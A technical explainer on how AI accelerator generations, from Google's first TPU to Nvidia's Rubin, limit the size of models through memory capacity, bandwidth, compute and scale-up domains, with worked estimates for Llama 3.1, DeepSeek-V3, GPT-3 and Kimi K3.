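# AI accelerator generations and the model sizes they are built to serve

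## How memory, bandwidth and compute limit the size of a model

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers. Most of those numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, which training adjusts and which stay fixed when people use the model. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion.

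Chip companies settle an accelerator's design years before anyone runs a model on it. They choose how much memory to put next to the processor, how fast the processor can read it and how many chips to wire together. Each choice suits some model sizes better than others, so the companies have to guess what future models will need. Whether they guessed well depends on what limits model size on a given machine. The machine may have too little memory to hold a larger model, too little compute to train it in a reasonable time or, even if the model fits, too little memory bandwidth to answer users quickly enough.

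### The machine

A die is a single piece of silicon. A package holds one or more dies along with their memory, and one package counts as one GPU here. The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked chips beside the processor that hold the model while it runs. Its capacity, in gigabytes, determines how much fits, and its bandwidth, in terabytes per second, determines how quickly the processor can access it. Nvidia's H100, the GPU on which Meta trained Llama 3.1, has 80 GB. The Rubin GPU of 2026 has 288 GB and a bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s, according to Nvidia's current specification.

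A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOPs per second. A chip's speed depends on the precision, which is the number of bits it uses to store or multiply each number. BF16 uses 16 bits, or two bytes, while FP8 uses one byte and FP4 half a byte. Going from BF16 to FP4 therefore shrinks a model to about a quarter of its size in memory. It also speeds up the arithmetic, from 4 petaFLOP/s to 35 on a Rubin GPU. Lower precision adds rounding error, and developers have to test how much is acceptable for each model.

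The largest models don't fit in one package, so they depend on the links between packages. A scale-up domain is a group of accelerators joined by the fastest available links, closely enough to work as one machine. For the H100 it was usually the eight GPUs of one server, and in Nvidia's GB200 and Rubin racks it is 72 GPUs. A slower scale-out network connects the domains. A Rubin GPU has 3 TB/s of bandwidth to the rest of its rack, nearly seven times the 0.45 TB/s it has to everything outside it. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) defines a domain's effective size as the number of accelerators over which the links sustain the bandwidth and low latency the work requires, rather than as a count of chips or plugs. The same wiring might therefore be a large domain for one model and a small one for another.

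### The model

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A dense model such as Llama 3.1 uses all of its parameters on every token. A mixture of experts replaces some of the network's large blocks with many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The machine has to store every expert, since the next token may need any of them, but it computes only the ones the router picked. Such a model has two sizes. Total parameters determine how much memory it needs, and active parameters, the ones that process a given token, determine how much arithmetic each token requires. Sparsity is total parameters divided by active parameters.

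The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek-AI (2024), describes a model with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, a sparsity of about 18. Each expert layer has 256 routed experts, of which each token uses eight, and one shared expert that every token uses. Kimi K3 has a higher sparsity of about 27. Its model card lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, with each token using 16 of 896 experts plus two shared ones.

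A model answers a request in two phases. It first processes all the input tokens in parallel, which is called prefill. It then generates the output one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each, which is called decode. To avoid repeating the prefill at each step, the machine keeps a KV cache, which stores the key and value vectors that attention uses for each earlier token. All users share the weights, but each needs a separate KV cache, and the memory this takes can differ greatly between models of similar size. Llama 3.1 405B stores a key and a value for each of eight heads in each of 126 layers. At 16 bits that comes to about half a megabyte per token, so one conversation that fills the model's 128K-token window takes well over 60 GB, most of an H100's memory. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version, which takes about 70 KB per token at the same precision, a seventh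 as much.

When a model is too big for one accelerator, engineers can split it in several ways. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different groups of accelerators, and each group passes its results to the next. Expert parallelism places different experts on different accelerators, so tokens must be sent to their experts and back. Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across accelerators, which must then exchange data several times per layer, so it is rarely used beyond the scale-up domain. Data parallelism only adds copies of the model, each processing different data.

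### How many accelerators a model needs

Xu and colleagues express the memory limit as a minimum number of accelerators:

accelerators ≥ (total parameters × bytes per parameter + runtime memory) ÷ (usable share of HBM × HBM per accelerator)

Runtime memory is the KV cache plus temporary results and communication buffers. Common serving software sets the usable share between 0.8 and 0.9 to leave some headroom. Serving a model in BF16 takes two bytes per parameter. Training takes around 16, because the training software also stores, for each weight, a gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), a more precise master copy, and the optimizer's running averages.

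A second minimum comes from time:

accelerators ≥ (6 × active parameters × training tokens) ÷ (peak FLOP/s × share of peak achieved × seconds allowed)

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. The forward pass uses two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, uses about four. The size of the training system is set by its memory requirement or its compute requirement, whichever calls for the larger system.

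Xu and colleagues work both out for Llama 3.1 405B. They assume that 80% of HBM is usable, leave runtime memory out, and give the training run 15.6 trillion tokens, 60 days and 40% of peak speed. A selection of their results:

| Accelerator | HBM | To hold the weights | To hold the training state | Peak BF16 petaFLOP/s | To train in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 13 | 102 | 0.989 | 18,478 |
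| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 6 | 45 | 2.250 | 8,125 |
| AMD MI300X | 192 GB | 6 | 43 | 1.307 | 13,983 |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 4 | 29 | 2.517 | 7,265 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 8 | 64 | about 0.780 | 23,438 |
| Google TPU v5p | 102 GB | 10 | 80 | 0.459 | 39,829 |
| Google TPU7x | 206 GB | 5 | 40 | 2.307 | 7,925 |

Time limits training far more than memory does. About a hundred H100s could hold the model and the extra data that training keeps in memory, but on the same assumptions they would need about 30 years to finish. For serving, the relevant figure is the 13 H100s in the memory column, which is more than the eight in one server. Meta serves the model in BF16 on 16 H100s, in two servers.

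*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports training the model on up to 16,000 H100s, and Xu and colleagues cite the closeness of that number to the estimate of 18,478 as a sanity check. The check is weaker than it looks because the parameter and token counts are Meta's own and the assumed 40% of peak is near the middle of the 38 to 43% that Meta measured. Only the 60-day training time was a free guess. At the 400 teraFLOP/s per GPU that Meta achieved on 16,384 GPUs, the formula gives about 67 days of uninterrupted training. The factor of six holds up well, since multiplying it by 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the total Meta states.

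A mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all its parameters but uses only some of them to compute each token. DeepSeek-V3 has more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, so it needs more memory at equal precision. But only 37 billion are active per token, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total. DeepSeek-AI finished pre-training in under two months on 2,048 H800s, a variant of the H100, using an eighth as many GPUs as Meta used for Llama. Inferring a model's size from the size of its training cluster, or the reverse, therefore requires knowing the model's sparsity.

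### Compute-optimal size

For a given budget of FLOP, the training formula fixes only the product of parameters and tokens, so a lab can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. The compute-optimal size is the one that gives the best result for that budget.

The Llama Team estimated the best model size for its compute budget by training small models, with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. At each budget, error plotted against model size formed a U-shaped curve, with the optimal size at the bottom. The optimal number of training tokens grew as the budget to the power 0.53. Extending that trend nearly four thousandfold, to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The curves also flattened as budgets grew, so at large scale a model somewhat larger or smaller than the optimum should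 perform almost as well. The team settled on 405 billion parameters.

If the compute-optimal number of tokens grows as compute to the power 0.53, the number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.47. Ten times the compute then calls for a dense model about three times larger. This relationship can be used to forecast model size from a hardware plan, but it assumes that labs want the compute-optimal size. Often they don't, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta trained its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models for much longer than is compute-optimal because they then perform better than a compute-optimal model with the same running cost.

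### The time it takes to write one token

Running costs depend on bandwidth, which neither formula so far includes. The plainest derivation of how they depend on it is in the blackboard lecture *Reiner Pope*, which the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel published in 2026. Pope worked on TPUs at Google and now runs MatX, a chip startup in which Patel has invested.

A machine that serves a model handles many requests together. The batch is the set of requests that it processes in one pass over the weights, and in decode each pass gives every request in the batch one more token. Pope's estimate of how long the pass takes has two parts:

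time for arithmetic = batch × active parameters ÷ arithmetic speed

time for memory = (bytes of weights + batch × context length × KV bytes per token) ÷ memory bandwidth

The pass takes at least as long as the slower of the two steps, fetching and calculating, because the chip can do both at once. Arithmetic speed here counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, so it is half the FLOP/s on a specification sheet. This estimate is a lower bound because it leaves out the arithmetic of attention and all communication between chips.

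"Bytes of weights" means all of the weights, even for a mixture of experts, because each token uses only a few experts but different tokens use different ones. If Kimi K3's router spread its choices evenly, a batch of 256 would leave only about 1% of the experts unused. The active parameters would be the better number for a single user on an otherwise idle machine, but large services don't run that way.

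With a small batch, the time per pass hardly depends on batch size, because almost all of it goes to reading the weights. This limits interactivity, the generation speed in tokens per second that one user sees, and the limit is lower for larger models. Batching also makes tokens cheaper, because all the requests in a batch share the cost of the pass. That cost is the machine time multiplied by a price per GPU-hour that reflects the total cost of ownership (hardware, power and data center). Pope told Patel that a token could cost a thousand times more without batching. Bigger batches keep lowering the cost per token until the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. Past that point, each extra request adds its own arithmetic and its own KV cache, so the cost per token stops falling. Faster tokens come from smaller batches, which split the cost among fewer requests, so a provider can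 sell them only at a higher price.

The point where the saving stops is easy to find. Leave the KV cache aside, set the two times equal, and rearrange:

batch = (arithmetic speed ÷ weights read per second) × (total parameters ÷ active parameters)

The first bracket depends on the hardware, and the second is the sparsity. Pope puts the hardware number at around 300 on most GPUs. The B200 comes close to this: its 2.25 petaFLOP/s in BF16 are 1.125 × 10^15 multiply-and-add pairs per second, and its bandwidth of about 8 TB/s delivers 4 × 10^12 two-byte weights per second, which gives a ratio of 281. An efficient batch is therefore about 300 times the sparsity, regardless of the size of the model. The ratio stayed roughly level from the A100 of 2020 to Blackwell because Nvidia raised speed and bandwidth together, but on Rubin the same division, using the FP4 speed for dense arithmetic, gives about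 460.

Pope's example mistakenly has DeepSeek-V3 activating 32 of its 256 experts, a sparsity of 8, which would put the batch at about 2,400. The model uses eight routed experts per token, but its attention layers and shared expert also work on every token, so sparsity is better measured across the whole model, as 671 billion total parameters over 37 billion active ones. That gives an efficient batch of about 5,400. Some evidence from practice suggests that the rule is roughly right. For a single expert, it requires about 300 tokens per pass, because each weight has to serve that many tokens before computing with it takes as long as reading it from memory. DeepSeek-AI reports that in decode an expert usually receives no more than 256 tokens, and that memory access is then the bottleneck. Pope thought operators would go to two or three times the balance point to make up for real-world inefficiency,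 but DeepSeek seems to have run a little below it, at least in late 2024.

Operators want weights and KV caches to fill the HBM they have paid for, and a pass has to read all of it once. The natural length of a pass is therefore capacity divided by bandwidth. For Rubin that is 288 GB over 19.2 TB/s, or 15 milliseconds, and Pope finds values near 20 milliseconds across many generations of HBM. A longer pass would only leave time to read the same weights twice, while a shorter one would leave part of the memory unused. He compares it to a train that departs every 20 milliseconds, full or not. A request that just misses one waits 20 milliseconds for the next and another 20 for the ride. At that rate, a batch of 5,400 produces about 270,000 tokens per second, which is roughly the traffic a provider needs before such a model runs efficiently.

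### Why the size of the scale-up domain matters

The bandwidth in these formulas is the combined bandwidth of all the accelerators that read at the same time, which depends on how the model is divided among them. Under expert parallelism, every GPU in the group reads its own experts at once, so 72 GPUs have 72 times the bandwidth of one. Under pipeline parallelism, a token must pass through the first group's layers before it enters the second group's, so a longer pipeline can hold a bigger model but doesn't read it any faster. Pope summarized this to Patel by saying that pipelining solves the capacity problem and a larger scale-up domain helps with bandwidth.

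Pipelining also doesn't reduce the memory each GPU needs for KV caches, only the memory it needs for weights. With four groups in a row, each group stores a quarter of every user's cache, but keeping all four busy takes four batches in flight instead of one, so the two effects cancel exactly. Each hop between racks also adds delay, which Pope guessed was a few milliseconds, though he warned that he could be off by a factor of ten.

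A pipeline does put little load on the slow scale-out network between racks, because it passes each token to the next group only once. An expert layer with eight active experts makes 16 transfers per token, eight to send it out and eight to collect the results. If the scale-up links within a rack are about eight times faster than the scale-out network, as Pope assumes, those 16 transfers still take twice as long as the single transfer between racks, so the slow links would not be the bottleneck even with one layer per rack. But if the experts of one layer were spread over two racks, half of the tokens would have to cross the slow network at every layer. Pope therefore concludes that one rack bounds the size of an expert layer.

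The claim that server size bounds model size is slightly too strong. DeepSeek-AI ran the decode phase of V3 on units of 320 GPUs in 40 servers, with one expert on each GPU, and the experts exchanged data over the scale-out network. DeepSeek-AI had to do a lot of engineering to make the delays bearable, and in the same report it asks chip vendors for hardware that would make the networks within and between servers look like one. But it did serve the model on eight-GPU servers, which is relevant to the argument over whether small servers held model sizes back.

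### A 2.8-trillion-parameter model on three machines

Kimi K3 is a convenient test case because its makers published its dimensions. They store its weights in MXFP4, which uses 4 bits per weight plus an 8-bit scale for every block of 32 weights, an average of 4.25 bits per weight. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the memory needed for the weights alone as 2.8 trillion weights × 4.25 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte, or about 1,488 GB.

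The table below divides that number by the capacity and the bandwidth of three machines. The times are calculated from published specifications, not measured. For the H100, the table uses 3.35 TB/s, the usual figure for the 80 GB version in eight-GPU servers. For the GB200, it uses 192 GB per GPU, from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025), and 8 TB/s. The 8 TB/s is derived from the cloud company Lambda's statement that Rubin's memory, at about 22 TB/s, is about 2.7 times faster than the HBM3e before it. Lambda's Rubin figure is out of date, so for Rubin the table uses the figures NVIDIA now lists, 19.2 TB/s per GPU and 1,400 TB/s per rack.

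| Machine | HBM | Weights as share of HBM | Combined bandwidth | Time to read the weights once | Ceiling for one user, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server, 8 GPUs | 0.64 TB | 232% | 27 TB/s | 56 ms | 18 |
| GB200 rack, 72 GPUs | 13.8 TB | 11% | 576 TB/s | 2.6 ms | 390 |
| Rubin rack, 72 GPUs | 20.7 TB | 7% | 1,400 TB/s | 1.1 ms | 940 |

(With the older bandwidth of 1,580 TB/s the Rubin time would be 0.9 ms. The ceilings assume one token per pass. Methods that draft several tokens ahead can beat them.)

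The model in the first row doesn't fit on the server, because its weights are more than twice the size of the server's memory. With 80% of HBM usable, it needs 24 H100s, or three servers. If the three servers form a pipeline, each reads its third of the weights in about 19 milliseconds, but a token passes through them one after another, so the reads still total 56 milliseconds, plus the time for the hops between servers. Spreading the experts over all 24 GPUs, as DeepSeek did, would cut the reading time to 19 milliseconds but shift the load to the scale-out network. In its launch post for K3, Kimi (2026) instead advises customers to serve the model on systems that connect 64 or more accelerators at high bandwidth. Both racks fit that description.

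The 1.1 milliseconds in the Rubin row is doubtful. Each of K3's 92 layers with experts has to send tokens out and bring them back, which makes 184 exchanges per pass. Xu and colleagues calculate that an exchange inside a layer of Llama 3.1 can take at most 4 to 10 microseconds if users are to get their tokens at a good pace. At 5 microseconds each, K3's exchanges would add up to 0.9 milliseconds, almost as long as reading the weights takes. On a machine this fast, link delay starts to matter as much as memory bandwidth, so even faster HBM would help a single user less than the formula suggests.

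The 7% counts only the weights, and KV caches quickly fill the rest of the memory. Pope remarked to Patel that a rack has far more memory than a trillion-parameter model requires, which is true of the weights alone. Suppose a Rubin rack serves DeepSeek-V3 with its weights in FP8, and every user has a context of 100,000 tokens, as someone working on a large codebase might. At 70 KB per token, each user needs 7 GB. After the weights and a 20% reserve, the rack has room for about 2,260 users, well under half of the 5,400 needed for an efficient batch.

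## 2015 to 2021: chips for small networks, then models split across many chips

Google's first TPU had enough memory for about 86 copies of the largest network in its regular workload. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, trace the chip to a 2013 projection that Google would have to double its data centers to run speech-recognition networks if people used voice search for three minutes a day. The company wanted a chip only for inference, which means running finished models, with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU. A team designed and built the chip and put it into service in 2015, all within 15 months.

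### Six networks and one chip

Jouppi and colleagues measured the TPU on six networks that represented 95% of the inference demand in Google's data centers. Two were fully connected networks (MLPs), two were LSTMs, which work through a sequence step by step, and two were convolutional networks (CNNs), which scan an image or a game board. The six included part of Google's translation system, the image classifier Inception and the Go program AlphaGo.

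| Network | Weights | Batch | Uses of each weight per read | Ceiling set by memory or arithmetic, trillion operations per second | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 20 million | 200 | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| MLP1 | 5 million | 168 | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| LSTM0 | 52 million | 64 | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| LSTM1 | 34 million | 96 | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| CNN0 | 8 million | 8 | 2,888 | 92 | 86.0 |
| CNN1 | 100 million | 32 | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 |

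(The ceilings are calculated from the chip's specifications.)

At one byte per weight, even CNN1 fills only about 1% of the 8 GiB of memory beside the chip, so one TPU could keep many models loaded at once. The designers also left spare room in the chip's 24 MiB main buffer, of which the six networks used at most 14 MiB.

The team misjudged the batch size, though. The chip has a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, which together perform about 46 trillion multiply-and-add pairs per second, and its memory delivers 34 billion weights per second. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a balance point of about 1,350, compared with around 300 for recent GPUs. An MLP or an LSTM uses each weight once per request, so it needs a batch of about 1,350 to keep the multipliers busy. The team had sized the buffer for batches of up to 2,048, and in 2014 some of Google's developers expected batches large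 enough to reach peak speed. But the same developers later asked for answers within 7 milliseconds. MLP0 could collect only 200 requests in that time, and it ran at 13% of peak.

CNNs avoid this limit because they apply the same weights at every position of the image. CNN0 uses each weight 2,888 times per read, which is 8 requests times 361. A Go board has 361 points, so CNN0 is presumably AlphaGo. CNN1 should have done nearly as well, but four of its layers are fully connected, and many of the others are too narrow to fill the grid.

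Jouppi and colleagues used a performance model of the chip to work out how they could have designed it better. Memory of the kind in Nvidia's K80, a GPU of the time, would have lowered the balance point to 250 and made the TPU about 3.2 times faster on Google's mix of work. A higher clock speed would have barely improved average performance, and a grid of 512 by 512 multipliers would have made the chip slightly slower. Even with its slow memory, the TPU was about 15 times as fast on that mix as one of the K80's two dies.

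All nine papers on neural-network accelerators at the main computer architecture conference in 2016 studied CNNs, but CNNs made up only 5% of Google's workload.

### Planning for growth

A chip has to run the networks of its last year in service as well as those of its first. The TPU team wrote that it was aiming at the needs of 2015 and beyond rather than those of 2013. In *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) estimated that neural networks grow by a factor of 1.5 each year. If a chip takes two years to design and deploy and then runs for three, networks will have grown 7.6-fold between the start of its design and its retirement. The chip therefore needs several times more memory and arithmetic than the networks that exist when design begins require. The first TPU took an unusually short 15 months to design and deploy, and to work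 that fast the team left out energy-saving features and support for sparse networks.

The 1.5 figure covers only size, and networks also change in kind. Looking back from the fourth TPU generation, Jouppi (2023) describes Google's production workloads as having changed "radically and rapidly". In *Architectures for the AI Era*, Jouppi (2025) recalls that in late 2014, while the first TPU was still at the factory, the team realized that new models were held back by a lack of training capacity. The first TPU couldn't train models at all, so the team started on a second TPU for training and joined 256 of these chips into a single machine with fast direct links.

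The third-generation TPU shows how little time designers have to revise a guess. Most of the team was still getting the second TPU to work, so they could make only limited changes to the logic. They doubled the capacity of each HBM stack and connected four times as many chips. The new machine was ten times as fast as its predecessor, mostly because it had more chips.

### Scaling laws and the jump in model size

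Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. An LSTM has to finish one word before it starts the next, but a transformer processes a whole training text in parallel, so it can use far more hardware. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how much the extra hardware would improve the models. They trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion (not counting the tables that turn words into numbers) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.

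The loss fell along smooth power laws. Doubling the number of parameters lowered it by about 5%, and this held across more than six orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues split training compute into model size, batch size and number of training steps to find the best use of a compute budget. Loss scales as model size to the power −0.076, batch size to the power −0.21 and steps to the power −0.76. Model size has the weakest effect, so it has to grow fastest to keep up with the other two. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of data only as compute to the power 0.27.

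Ten times the compute therefore called for a model 5.4 times larger, batches 1.7 times larger and only 7% more steps. This suited hardware buyers, because extra chips are much easier to use on a larger model than on a longer sequence of steps. Meta's later estimate for Llama 3 would make the model only about three times larger for the same increase in compute. But in 2020 the exponent of 0.73 was the best estimate available, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits it with leading to models of GPT-3's size.

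OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion just over a year later. At a growth rate of 1.5 times a year, that increase would have taken almost 12 years. GPT-3 was also a bold extrapolation, since it was more than a hundred times larger than any model Kaplan and colleagues had fitted their curves to.

### Splitting a layer across GPUs

Training on many GPUs usually used data parallelism, so a model had to fit on one GPU. On Nvidia's 32 GB V100, this limited transformers to roughly a billion parameters.

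*Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) used a form of tensor parallelism in which the GPUs rarely need to exchange data. Half of a transformer layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every number in the result and multiplies by a second matrix. *Megatron-LM* splits the first matrix by columns, so each GPU has complete values for its share of the outputs and can apply the function alone. Splitting by rows would give each GPU only a partial sum for every output, and the GPUs would have to add these up before applying the function, because applying it to each partial sum and then adding generally gives a different result. The second matrix is split by rows, and the GPUs add up the partial sums once, at the end. The other half of the layer, attention, is easier to split because it consists of separate heads that the GPUs can divide among themselves.

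This leaves two exchanges per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The largest model Shoeybi and colleagues trained had 8.3 billion parameters in 72 layers, so it needed 288 exchanges each time a group of GPUs processed a piece of training data. They kept each copy of the model on eight GPUs within one server, where the links ran at 300 GB/s, and spread 64 copies over 512 GPUs. The system ran at 76% of the speed 512 GPUs would reach without communicating. To their knowledge, the model was the largest of its kind that anyone had trained.

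The Megatron-LM paper also noted that a model of more than 16 billion parameters would need more memory than the 16 GPUs in its server had, and suggested combining tensor with pipeline parallelism across servers. Microsoft trained a 17-billion-parameter model with Megatron within months. The 16-billion limit works out to 32 bytes of training memory per parameter, twice the usual 16. The other 16 bytes presumably went to intermediate results and buffers.

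### GPT-3 on the V100 and the A100

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists GPT-3's weights at 350 GB in 16-bit precision. That is 11 times the memory of a V100, the GPU on which OpenAI trained the model. In May 2020, the month OpenAI published GPT-3, Nvidia introduced the A100 with 40 GB of memory, and it added an 80 GB version that November. The table gives the number of GPUs that GPT-3 needed. The two middle columns assume, as before, that 80% of the memory is usable. The last column uses Megatron's 32 bytes per parameter and assumes that all of the memory is usable.

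| GPU | To hold the weights | To hold the training state (16 bytes per parameter) | To train at Megatron's 32 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 32 GB | 14 | 110 | 175 |
| A100, 40 GB | 11 | 88 | 140 |
| A100, 80 GB | 6 | 44 | 70 |

Training the model in months rather than years required many more GPUs than holding its training state. Patel and Singh give the training compute as 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about 330 GPU-years at the 29.5 teraFLOP/s per GPU that Shoeybi and colleagues reached on 512 V100s. The 110 V100s that could just hold the training state would have needed three years, and a thousand V100s about four months.

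Training required a large cluster whether or not the model fit on one chip, but serving a model as large as GPT-3 departed from earlier practice. Before large language models, inference in data centers usually ran on a single chip, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). GPT-3 needed 11 of the first A100s for its weights alone, more than one eight-GPU server could provide. Its KV cache took another 4.7 MB per token, nine times as much as Llama 3.1 405B needs, so a conversation that filled its window of 2,048 tokens took 9.7 GB. Two servers with 16 A100s between them had room for the weights and 16 such conversations, but an efficient batch would have been in the hundreds.

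The 80 GB version of the A100 had enough memory to fit GPT-3's weights in one server. Only the memory had changed from the earlier version, so the upgrade isn't evidence that Nvidia had foreseen GPT-3. A chip company can change memory capacity fairly late if denser memory stacks become available, but it has much less room to change the arithmetic units or the links between chips.

### The memory wall

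Such mismatches seemed likely to get much worse. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that between 2018 and 2022 the largest transformers grew 410-fold every two years and the compute to train them 750-fold, while the memory of a single GPU only doubled every two years. Over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth grew by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth of links between chips by 1.4. Over the two decades, these rates compound to about 60,000-fold for arithmetic speed, 100-fold for memory bandwidth and 30-fold for the links.

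To compare models with chips, Gholami and colleagues divided a GPU's memory in bytes by six to get roughly the maximum number of parameters it can train. This allows more than 5 billion parameters on a 32 GB V100, but Megatron fit only 1.2 billion, so the gap between model size and GPU capacity was wider than their chart suggests.

The next table compares their rates with the actual changes from the 40 GB A100 of 2020 to the Rubin GPU of 2026. The A100 had 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, 0.6 TB/s over its fast links and 312 teraFLOP/s in BF16. For model size, the table compares GPT-3 with Kimi K3. For links, the lower rate uses the 3 TB/s given earlier for Rubin, and the higher rate uses the 3.6 TB/s that Nvidia first announced.

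| Growth every two years | Gholami and colleagues | 2020 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 410× | 2.5× |
| Memory per GPU | 2× | 1.9× |
| Peak arithmetic | 3.0× | 2.3× in BF16, 4.8× from BF16 to FP4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6× | 2.3× |
| Links between chips | 1.4× | 1.7× to 1.8× |

Model growth has slowed greatly. If the largest models had kept growing 410-fold every two years, the largest in 2026 would have about 10^19 parameters. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3, which is growth of about 1.6 times a year, close to the 1.5 that Google's designers were planning for. Some closed models may be larger, but one ten times the size of K3 would raise the rate to only 5.4-fold every two years. The 410-fold rate fit a few years when labs made a one-time move from training on a handful of GPUs to training on thousands.

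The hardware rates have held up better, and memory bandwidth has grown faster than its old trend. In BF16, arithmetic speed and bandwidth have grown at the same rate since the A100, and arithmetic has pulled ahead only through lower precision. Comparing speeds alone overstates that gap, because an FP4 weight is a quarter the size of a BF16 weight and takes a quarter of the time to read. Taking both effects together, a Rubin GPU does a little over twice as much arithmetic per weight read as an A100. Ma and Patterson expect the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth to keep widening, and point out that the speed of Nvidia's GPUs at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while bandwidth rose 17-fold, but language models don't use 64-bit arithmetic.

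Memory capacity has kept up with arithmetic less well. *FengHuang* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that arithmetic speed per gigabyte of GPU memory rose about 34-fold from the V100 to the GB200. Most of this must again come from lower precision, because at 16 bits the ratio is only three times higher on the B200 than on the V100. The paper also shows that the memory models need has kept growing since GPT-3, while the arithmetic for each generated token has stayed flat or fallen, thanks to mixtures of experts. DeepSeek-V3 has almost four times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses about a fifth as many for each token. Companies that needed more memory therefore had to buy chips with more arithmetic capacity than they could fully use.

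### Hardware also selects models

Chip designers have had to keep up with new models, but Sara Hooker argued in the 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that hardware also influences research, because an idea can win by suiting the available hardware and software rather than by being better than its rivals. Neural networks lacked suitable hardware for decades, until researchers repurposed GPUs that companies had built for video games. Hooker worried that specialized chips put ideas that don't suit them at a greater disadvantage. Once the industry has optimized its hardware for large matrix multiplications, an idea that needs something else runs slowly, looks worse than it is and attracts less work.

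Gholami and colleagues observed something similar with memory. Each time GPU memory grew, researchers designed new models to use it, and most designs fit on a single chip because splitting a model is hard. They also name graph neural networks as a loser of the lottery, since these need a lot of bandwidth and make poor use of accelerators built for peak arithmetic. The timing alone can't settle whether memory shaped the models or the models shaped memory, since chip companies also add memory because models need it. Kaplan and colleagues offer more direct evidence of hardware's influence, writing that researchers typically train smaller models for longer than is efficient "because of hardware constraints". Memory limits also led them to train their own models of more than a billion parameters with Adafactor, an optimizer that uses less memory.

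GPT-3 is a counterexample, as it was far too large for any chip of its time. Gholami and colleagues accept such exceptions but attribute them to big companies with dedicated engineering teams. Hardware may have a more lasting effect on a model's internal design than on its size. Patel and Singh interpret a series of changes to attention as driven by hardware, because each one shrinks the KV cache and so saves memory bandwidth. At 4,000 tokens, GPT-3 needs about 19 GB of cache, while Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 needs 1.3 GB.

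A chip design can also prove poorly suited to later models. The startups Cerebras and Groq filled large dies with SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself, to avoid slower external memory. Ma and Patterson say this approach was plausible when the companies started, about a decade ago. Language models soon outgrew the SRAM, and both companies had to add external memory to their designs.

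## 2022 to 2024: the eight-GPU server and the pause in model growth

Nvidia introduced the H100 in the spring of 2022 with 80 GB of memory, the same as the larger-memory version of the A100. Yet in its technical introduction to the chip, NVIDIA (2022) wrote that transformers had grown 275-fold every two years for the past five years and now had trillions of parameters. The H100 tripled the A100's speed in BF16, to about 1 petaFLOP/s, and roughly doubled its memory bandwidth, but fitting larger models required lower precision and more GPUs linked together.

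The lower precision was FP8, which the A100 didn't support. It doubles the speed of the arithmetic again and lets eight H100s hold up to 640 billion parameters, compared with 320 billion for eight A100s in BF16. FP8 numbers cover a narrow range, so Nvidia added a "transformer engine", which tracks the size of the numbers each layer produces, rescales them to fit and chooses between 8 and 16 bits.

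Nvidia planned a second layer of switches between servers to join more GPUs. Inside a server, each H100 can send 450 GB/s to the other seven GPUs. The new switches would have connected 32 servers into a scale-up domain of 256 GPUs. Each GPU could have sent up to 225 GB/s beyond its own server, 4.5 times as fast as over InfiniBand, the usual scale-out network. The domain would have had 20.5 TB of memory, nearly as much as the Rubin rack of 2026.

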